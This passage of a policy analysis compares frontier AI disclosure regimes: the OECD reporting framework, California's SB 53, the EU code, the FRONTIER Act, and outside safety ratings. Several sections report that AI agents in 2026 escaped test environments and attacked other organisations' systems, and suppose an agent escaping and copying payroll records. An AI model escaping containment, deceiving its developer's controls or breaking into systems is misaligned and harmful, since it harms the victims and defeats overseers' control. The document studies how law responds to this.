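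Bogen and colleagues report that filling in the reporting form can help a company find gaps, settle who is responsible for what and bring scattered policies together. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications likewise says that participants found the process useful for internal coordination. A company could gain these benefits without publishing the form, though the prospect of publication probably makes staff take the work more seriously.

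Bogen and colleagues recommend asking companies for some facts that are harder to state vaguely. A report could explain how independent the safety team is from the product teams, who has authority over high-risk decisions, and what the board oversees. It could also state whether an outsider had audited any part of the report and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found.

### Version 2.0

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the framework, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. Model developers, application developers and deployers each concentrate on the questions that fit their role, and new questions cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help. According to the announcement, carried by IT-Online, the changes would extend the framework "beyond large model developers". The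 OECD particularly wanted more small and medium-sized companies to take part.

Some in industry had asked for similar changes. *From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency*, a business post on the OECD's site, had recommended covering the whole supply chain and adding material on agents. This doesn't prove companies dictated the revision, because the spread of agents was an obvious reason to update the form anyway.

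More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026). By 30 November, fewer than half of them appeared in its list of published reports. Mistral AI had pledged but was not on the list. Anthropic was not among the organisations named as pledging, but it did report.

By then the list contained 35 reports for 2026. At least ten came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had produced none in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again, and the Canadian developer Cohere joined them. At least nine of the 25 organisations from the first round had not filed a new report more than 12 months after their last one, which is a ground for delisting under the OECD's rules.

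The tick-boxes should make comparison easier. OECD staff explain in *Inside AI risk management* that readers can now see how many organisations report a practice as well as how they carry it out. Because each role has separate questions, the framework can also include more small firms without reducing what frontier developers are asked to report.

Totals across such different organisations may reveal little about frontier models. A second staff post, *Governing agentic AI*, covers the 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. Twenty-six of the organisations build or deploy agents. Of these, 20 report specific ways of identifying risks from agents, and eight assess the whole system, including the tools and data that an agent can access. One of the eight is a micro-enterprise, a firm with fewer than ten employees, and it counts as much in the totals as a company with agents in thousands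 of product releases. If a dozen careful consultancies join next year, the percentages will improve even if no frontier developer changes its practices.

In January, Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate "HAIP-lite" for organisations with few resources, "rather than lowering expectations for the main framework". The OECD simplified the main framework instead. This keeps all organisations on one form, but a separate form would have made it easier to ask frontier developers for test results, details of internal deployment and other facts that a small firm could not supply.

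### Why silence should look like bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, gave a reason to expect disclosure to spread without a law. Suppose products have safety scores from 0 to 100, all equally common. Each seller knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay more for a product they expect to be safer.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume that each product was average and scored 50. Any seller above 50 would then gain by publishing its score. That would leave only sellers below 50 silent, so buyers would lower their estimate for a silent seller to 25. Now sellers between 25 and 50 would gain by publishing, and the estimate would fall to 12.5. This would continue until all but the worst sellers would gain by publishing, and buyers would assume that any silent seller was among the worst.

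Some companies describe the Hiroshima framework in similar terms. In a post on the OECD's site, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce presents disclosure as a way to compete. That argument depends on several conditions, most of which are at least partly unmet here. If it were generally true, reporting would spread on its own and the reports would become more detailed each year.

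Reports are reliable only if companies can prove their claims, and the OECD doesn't verify what organisations write. A company with weak safety practices can submit a report that describes strong ones, so a careful reader should give little credit to a good report and conclude little from a missing one. Outside audits could fix this, but the framework doesn't require them.

**Disclosure must be cheap.** Suppose that publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points. A seller with a score of 20 would be left with 10 after publishing. If it stayed silent along with everyone below it, buyers would also value it at 10, the average of the silent group, so sellers below 20 would keep quiet. Staff time is a serious cost for a small company, and version 2.0 should reduce it. Staff time can hardly explain why Meta hasn't reported, though a large company may worry more about lawsuits, trade secrets and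 bad publicity.

**Disclosure works only if buyers notice who is silent.** If only half of them do, and the other half assume that every silent seller scores 50, sellers who score below about 33 do better by staying silent. About half the people who answered Bogen and colleagues' survey had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Awareness is presumably lower among ordinary customers, who aren't on AI mailing lists.

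Buyers must know that the seller has the information. Readers often can't tell whether a silent company found something bad or never looked, as with omissions under a materiality rule, so its silence is weaker evidence of a problem.

**The people who read the reports must care about the harm and be able to respond.** Buyers in the economic model pay less for unsafe products. A developer's customers may not, because much of the harm can fall on other people, as in the earlier outbreak example. Customers may even welcome a report of a powerful hacking ability that would alarm a regulator.

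What counts as silence is also somewhat unclear. Meta's absence from the OECD's list doesn't show that it is hiding something, since it has published safety policies elsewhere. A company that does report can still leave out the awkward parts, and open-ended questions make such gaps hard to spot. The new tick-boxes help because an empty box is visible, but ticking one takes no effort and nobody checks whether the answer is true.

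Bogen and colleagues warn that companies may also resist making reports easier to compare if this would expose their weaknesses relative to rivals. They describe a study in which University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 organisations that had reported and found objections to the researchers' proposal to score or rank the reports. Scores could be crude or unfair, but a company with excellent practices gains little by describing them if readers cannot tell good reports from bad ones.

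### Endorsements and duties

Governments could give firms more reason to report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments consider Hiroshima reports when they buy AI systems or award funding. So far, international bodies have mostly endorsed reporting without requiring it.

The G7 created the framework but does not require companies to use it. A further group of supporters, the HAIP Friends Group, had grown to 57 countries and one region by January 2026, although organisations based in 13 of those countries were not eligible to report. According to an OECD account of their meeting, ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, whose work now falls under the OECD, named wider participation in the framework among their priorities. That gives the OECD a mandate to recruit more companies.

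The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in March 2024, which doesn't bind companies. The business post on the OECD's site describes the Hiroshima framework as aligned with that resolution. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Partnership on AI announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations can record what they are doing to make AI trustworthy. The hub is due to open to the public in spring 2027. It is the non-profit's own voluntary project, and the UN doesn't require anyone to contribute.

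The joint statement that 21 countries and the EU issued in September 2026 also places no legal duty on developers. Governments can use one to support common reporting, but a company has to report only when a law, regulator or contract requires it.

The standards bodies ISO and IEC come closer to providing outside checks. Their 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assesses risks and assigns responsibility. An independent body can inspect the organisation and certify that it meets them, which is a much more thorough check than confirming that its links work. However, the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Certification covers only the management system, so a company can be certified without publishing the results of its dangerous-capability tests.

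No Chinese developers are on the OECD's list, but staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The report calls for coordinated verification, so that outsiders can check safety commitments, compare them and track them over time. It also assesses 24 countries on public information up to 31 August 2026, and finds that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report creates no duty, and any such arrangements would have to come from the countries' own laws and regulators.

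## What the law makes developers disclose

By December 2026, several governments had turned parts of these voluntary schemes into law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted SB 315. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet the safety duties in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. The United States has no equivalent federal law, but members of the House of Representatives have introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act.

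Under these laws, a large developer can't opt out of reporting, as Meta has done with the Hiroshima framework. It still has considerable choice over what it discloses, because the American state laws require a safety framework without specifying how strict it must be.

### Who reports, and to whom

California's law was a compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a way to shut down their models. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, requires openness instead, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The law follows the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended three months earlier.

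The table compares SB 53, the safety chapter of the EU code, and the federal bill. The American columns follow the legal texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The EU incident deadlines come from *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

| | California, SB 53 | EU code, safety chapter | FRONTIER Act (bill only) |
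|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most safety duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Companies that sign; the AI Act's safety duties start at 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What the public sees | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risks | Safety framework; a report with each new model; a redacted yearly audit |
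| What only the authority sees | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Full framework and model reports; incident reports | Incident reports; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; unredacted copies of published documents |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
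| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or to comply with other laws | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | Much as in California |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

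New York's law is quite similar to California's, according to Kodama and Chen, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires more detailed frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, groups Illinois with them because all three states' laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts take a similar approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

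The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so its rules reach more companies. The EU's code also covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not. SB 53 concerns only "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A chatbot that harmed a thousand vulnerable users one at a time would fall outside the definition.

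The penalties differ even more than they appear to in the table. If Tarnfield, which has annual revenue of $10 billion, left a required document unpublished for 30 days, California could fine it $1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue. The limit would be $30 million under the federal bill and $300 million under the AI Act.

### What Californians can read

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The statute does not specify which tests to run or where to set a threshold. The legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the law makes reporting mandatory without creating a standard form.

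All frontier developers must also publish a report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough. The law doesn't require developers to report how many times they ran a test or how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, which are among the first details STREAM calls for. Tarnfield's bare sentence about scoring 41% on a laboratory test might well pass as a summary.

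The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That might cover Tarnfield's other omission, the 14 successful break-ins it left out when it reported 3 of 40. The published figure was true, but a prosecutor could argue that it misled readers about what the model can do. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and Tarnfield would reply that its statement qualified because the form asked only for a "result". This prohibition is the closest SB 53 comes to a materiality rule. The federal bill would also forbid a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in a model report, but knowledge is harder to prove.

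The public sees much less about models that companies use internally. Large developers send summaries of the risks from this use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders have to rely on the office to notice when one lacks detail and ask for more.

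When a company redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. It doesn't have to send the original to the state, so an official who doubted the explanation would first need a reason to investigate. The FRONTIER Act would fix this by requiring companies to send the Commerce Department the unredacted version.

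SB 53 also provides no routine way to check compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The act does protect whistleblowers. A developer may not punish staff who handle serious risks for reporting a substantial danger to the authorities, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. But only the Attorney General can sue over the disclosure duties, and the penalty clause names only large developers, so smaller frontier developers face no fine under that clause for ignoring their duties under the act.

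### When a model escapes and nobody gets hurt

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. SB 53 had been in force for months, but according to CalMatters, the law sets a high threshold for which incidents a company must report.

The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft or alteration of model weights and loss of control over a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The last is a model using deception to undermine its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

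Suppose one of Tarnfield's agents escapes from a test, breaks into a payroll company and copies 200,000 records. The clean-up costs $3 million and nobody is hurt. Tarnfield would probably not have to report this in California unless the agent had also deceived Tarnfield in a way that suggested a risk of catastrophe. The EU code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The FRONTIER Act drops California's condition about death or injury, so Tarnfield would have to report the loss of control within 72 hours.

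The definition of which incidents must be reported matters more than the deadline, because cutting 15 days to 72 hours makes no difference to an event the law doesn't count. A company that wants to weaken a law would also be more tempted to change the definition. Few voters would notice the words "resulting in death or bodily injury" in a list, but a proposal to extend a deadline from three days to fifteen is easy to understand.

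After the first notice, the EU code says a developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the root cause, the chain of events and what the company has changed. California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. From January 2027, the state's emergency office will publish yearly totals of the incidents it reviewed, without naming the companies.

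OpenAI itself asked California to expand the law after the attacks. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models in training or testing for serious incidents, which it described as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This proposal would cover the payroll break-in and is hard to describe as an attempt to weaken the law. Even so, legislators should not simply copy the wording, because it might not cover a model that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any files.

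### Holding a company to its own promises

SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a fine if a large developer breaks a promise in its framework. This is an improvement on the Seoul commitments, which no court could enforce, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

Tarnfield's lawyers might compare two sentences for its framework:

- "We will not release a model that succeeds in more than 10 of 40 attempts to break into a network under our best set-up."
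- "We will apply safeguards appropriate to the level of cyber risk."

The first sentence would have stopped Tarnfield from releasing the model that succeeded 14 times. Under the second, Tarnfield could add a filter it considered appropriate and release the model, and the state would struggle to prove a violation. Both sentences satisfy the duty to describe an approach, but a careful lawyer would recommend the second because it creates little legal risk.

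A company can also change the promises in its framework. If the change is material, SB 53 requires the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not require the justification to be good, and no official has to approve the change.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change that month under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

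A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops while its rivals continue, the technology still arrives, perhaps from developers who take less care. Anthropic also built the new policy around published risk reports and safety roadmaps, so it weakened a safety rule while offering more disclosure. But the new condition exempts the situation in which the old pledge mattered most. A company far ahead can pause easily, but an outsider would most want a commitment to hold when several companies are level, because each then has a strong reason to keep going.

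SB 53 would not have prevented such a change even in the framework the law requires a company to publish. Promises in a separate voluntary policy may be weaker, because the duty to comply covers the statutory framework. Tarnfield could put its ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and cautious legal wording in the statutory framework.

If companies were forbidden to loosen their frameworks, they would make very few promises, and they could be stuck with a threshold set in 2026 that measures the wrong thing by 2028. AEI argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The alternative to freezing each company's promises is a public minimum that no framework may fall below, but someone has to write it, and the companies know the most about what it should contain.

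### How a private standard gains legal force

A legislature can't write a statute for every new test, so frontier AI laws refer to standards that others write. They do this in three main ways, which give whoever writes the standard different amounts of power.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A company might say that it manages risk under ISO/IEC 42001 and reports its biology tests according to STREAM. It could choose different standards, or explain why it uses only part of one. But once it promises in its framework to follow a voluntary standard, it can be fined for breaking that promise.

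The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" deserves some suspicion. If the five largest developers agreed that three test runs were enough, the law would require each of them to address that consensus, even if independent scientists thought ten were necessary. Still, the law doesn't require a court to treat three runs as adequate. Critics can point to a better standard, and the legislature can act on their advice.

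Another route is to accept compliance with one regime as compliance with another. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it is substantially equivalent to California's rules or stricter, and must withdraw the designation if that stops being true. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rules satisfies California's incident-reporting section as long as it meets them. If it breaks them, it also breaks California law.

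This saves a company from reporting the same event twice, but it also means that a change in federal policy could alter what California receives. Suppose an industry body drafted a definition of "incident" and a federal agency copied it into guidance. Once California designated the guidance, the industry's definition would determine which events companies had to report to satisfy the state's law. The main protection is that the emergency office judges whether the federal standard is equivalent, but an office with few technical staff may find it hard to tell whether an unfamiliar definition is as strict as its own.

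The EU gives outside standards the most weight. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer that complies with a European harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Until one exists, developers can rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance, though a code doesn't create quite the same formal presumption.

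A developer that refuses both must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". This applies to Meta, which declined to sign the voluntary code. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines that suggest such a company compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps. The guidelines also warn that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the EU's AI Office will know less about how it complies. The Commission has had the power to enforce its requests since August 2026.

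How much a company gains by influencing a standard depends on how the law uses it. Tarnfield's engineers, for example, got the drafting committee to adopt a vague "result" box. If the standard is only advice, it gives Tarnfield a respectable excuse for reporting 3 of 40. If a law makes companies explain which standards they use, Tarnfield can cite this one but may still be criticised for choosing it. If compliance creates a legal presumption, a regulator who wants the other figure has to overcome a standard that the law already recognises, or get it revised. The committee's wording then has much the same effect as an amendment to a statute, usually with far fewer people watching.

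Capture can also take the form of an expensive standard, which smaller rivals can't ignore once it has legal weight. Computing and revenue thresholds limit this danger by exempting most small firms, at least until they grow.

Lawmakers can still reasonably use outside standards. The EU code, for example, contains many useful details that would be hard to keep up to date in a statute. Under the code, signatories should normally bring in independent evaluators for a new model, unless it counts as safer than an earlier model or similarly safe. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release and, where security allows, a version of the model with few safeguards. Testing that version would be similar to the test of Tarnfield's stripped-down model that produced the 66% score. Weak standards can gain legal force by the same route as strong ones, so public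 officials need to judge a standard before giving it legal effect and be able to withdraw their approval.

### California considers minimum standards

SB 53 leaves many decisions to the officials who carry it out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November study for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines these decisions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and which incident reports officials should handle first. The study predicts that the early decisions will shape California's approach for years.

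Ziosi and her co-authors defend the law's basic design. Acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, so a law that produces evidence can help policymakers decide what to do next. They also say California needs stronger evaluation, adequate information about serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that fully automate the development of their successors. Their defence works only if the evidence is good. If companies summarise their tests vaguely and most escapes fall outside the definition of an incident, the state could collect reports for years without learning much about the risks.

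One of the study's writers has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another to Anthropic. A member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI. According to its notes, which list these moves, all three worked on the study at their previous institutions. The moves show that people who advise on the law can end up at the office that administers it or the companies it covers, but they don't discredit the study's recommendations.

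California is considering a stricter approach. Newsom had said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", and in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend changes. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), it proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies. Newsom had also told agencies to speed up two new laws on independent verifiers and auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

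CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes other recommendations. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, report a wider range of incidents, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The new state standards would refer to national and international ones, so California would still need to decide which ones to include.

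The recommendations aren't binding, and the legislature would have to approve them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December and can introduce bills then. Until they pass one, large developers' legal duties in California remain those in SB 53.

### Two federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act would also replace developers' voluntary promises with minimum standards set by law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee.

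Much of the bill resembles SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk and most of the topics listed for a framework. The main addition is an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. Large developers would need a yearly outside audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether their frameworks were adequate.

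The bill defines adequate safeguards as those good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This is reasonable in principle, but it gives companies plenty of room to argue. A developer could justify a large risk by claiming that its model would save a million lives through medical research, and an assessor would find it difficult to check either the benefit or the risk.

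Two other details could favour the companies. First, the Under Secretary would have only 180 days to write rules for a technical industry, so a new office would probably rely on material developers had already prepared. The bill requires the normal federal rulemaking process, in which the public can comment on a draft, but a company with fifty safety staff can usually say more about a test threshold than a consumer group can. Second, the Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, which would excuse some developers from the law, but could not lower them. Only Congress could extend the law to cheaper models that proved just as dangerous.

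Americans for Responsible Innovation published a different plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August, before its October proposal on using AI to build AI. The plan would cover developers that use at least 10^26 operations to train a model and spend $100 million a year on training. Their frameworks would have to meet federal standards on weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. In its framework, each company would explain why its tests were sufficient, define thresholds by test results or model behaviour, and state when it would notify the government and under what conditions it would stop development or deployment.

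ARI distinguishes companies' "input" into standards from their "authorship" of them. Developers would contribute research and evidence from their own practice, but the regulator would decide what the standard contained. The distinction is sensible but can be hard to see in practice. If an agency receives only one complete draft, from a developer, and changes just a few words, the agency is formally the author even though the developer wrote most of the rule.

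The plan also addresses the Anthropic problem. The regulator would regularly update the minimum, and no update could reduce the public's safety margin. Better science could justify relaxing a technical requirement, but competition from a rival could not by itself justify accepting more risk. A company could still promise more than the minimum and later withdraw the extra part, but if it had shown that a stronger measure worked, the regulator could require that measure of every developer in the next update. That might make companies hesitate to demonstrate expensive safeguards, because they could then be required to keep paying for them.

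ARI would have developers file confidential reports every quarter on how far they had automated AI research, and report a material change within four business days. The reports would rely on measures that an outsider could audit, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of that work's results that a person examines. Estimates of how many hours of human work the AI had replaced would only supplement these measures. The government would publish periodic totals, and only the part on safety, evaluation and oversight would have public summaries.

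The proposals could also affect state law. ARI would accept federal compliance in place of a state duty only where the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well, and states could go further. Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act was developed as part of a wider package, the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft of that package would, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Under its own terms, SB 53 gives way where federal law overrides it. If Congress passed such a block together with weak federal requirements, companies could escape stricter state rules by persuading Congress alone. A strong federal minimum would apply to them even in states that had never passed a law.

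## What published reports have revealed and left out

The OECD publishes companies' reports without judging their substance, and California's law doesn't provide for grading the reports it requires, so outside groups have tried to judge and grade companies' reports themselves. Some count how much a company discloses. Others grade the promises in its safety framework, and some also look at how it behaves. A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

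### Counting disclosures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, including data, labour and energy, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release. The researchers, from Stanford and three other universities, asked companies to submit reports but had to find the information themselves for six of them.

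The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If so, the pressure to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom described stops affecting companies once they reach the middle of the rankings.

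The average fell partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, says that the team made several indicators stricter and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But some companies also disclosed less than before. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter indicators alone are unlikely to explain such different losses, although Mistral's score may also have suffered because the researchers had to gather its information themselves.

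Companies usually published results from tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

The index measures openness in general, and safety is only one part of it. A company can earn credit for disclosing how much water it used in training and for naming the outsiders who tested its model before release. A high score therefore doesn't show that a company has disclosed the facts that matter most for safety.

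### Grading the promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit group, looked only at safety frameworks. They graded the 12 companies that had published one since the Seoul summit. Their 65 weighted criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs itself. A framework scores zero on a criterion it doesn't mention and up to 100% for a complete and detailed commitment, and "we will" earns more than "we may consider".

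Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal without developing new practices.

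None of the 12 companies committed to a process for finding previously unidentified kinds of risk. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

The grades cover what a company has promised, but a company can break or change its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite a commitment to share its test results. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber tests. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published the month after the model came out.

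The grading also gives a company credit for having a threshold, whether or not the threshold is sensible. A company that committed to stop only when a model could destroy a city would earn credit for being specific.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, tries to judge companies as a whole. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The evidence includes model reports, news coverage, scores on safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from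 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

The table compares these results with those from the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) and from the two other gradings.

| Company | Safety Index, December 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI's grading of frameworks | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | 34% | Middle group |
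| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | 33% | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | 20% | Middle group (as Google) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | 21% | Middle group |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | No framework | Not scored |
| Alibaba | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No framework | Middle group |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | 16% | Bottom group |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No framework | Middle group |
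| Mistral AI | Not graded | F (0.33) | No framework | Bottom group |
| IBM | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | Top group |

Small changes between the two editions mean little. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported OpenAI's new grade as a C, but the company's average had fallen by only 0.03, and the index lists the same score as a C+ in one place. Two reviewers had left since December and one had joined, which could easily cause a drop of 0.03. The falls of about half a point for xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss.

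A company can also improve its grade by answering the institute's survey, since doing so is one of the indicators. Meta answered in 2026 but not in 2025, and its information-sharing grade rose from D- to D+. xAI stopped answering, and its information-sharing grade fell from C to D. Other evidence changed too, so the survey may explain only part of each change.

The reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause development. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet the panel's average grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ to B-, probably because the new policy is the most detailed of the nine companies' and includes outside reviews. That grade would mislead a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic would stop development in an emergency.

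### Where the scores disagree

IBM, which discloses a great deal about how it builds its models, has the highest score for transparency, but it isn't among the 12 companies whose safety frameworks SaferAI graded. DeepSeek is in the middle group for transparency and gets an F for safety. Its two results are compatible because a developer can let anyone download its model without explaining how it would handle a dangerous one.

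Two gradings of safety disagree over Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. Meta had described specific ways its models might cause a catastrophe and how it would monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind used looser phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead overall because it also counts research, testing and other conduct. An investor worried about broken promises might prefer SaferAI's approach, while a government that wants to know which company tests most thoroughly might prefer the institute's.

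None of the three would have caught Tarnfield's omission of its 14 successful break-ins. The transparency index would probably credit the company for publishing a risk evaluation, and SaferAI doesn't grade model reports. The Future of Life Institute does use them, and its reviewers might complain that Tarnfield said little about its methods. But the institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

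### The raters' own interests

The Future of Life Institute doesn't depend on AI companies for money. Its largest donation came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. But it has strong views on AI, and organised both the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. Endorsing that statement is one of the index's indicators, so a company that disagrees with the institute's campaign loses credit.

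The institute also has personal links to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic ranks first. Elon Musk was an early donor, and his company xAI gets an F. Neither man assigned the grades, and SaferAI independently put Anthropic first, so there is little reason to think these links decided the ranking. But readers can't check the reviewers for bias, because the institute keeps their individual grades secret.

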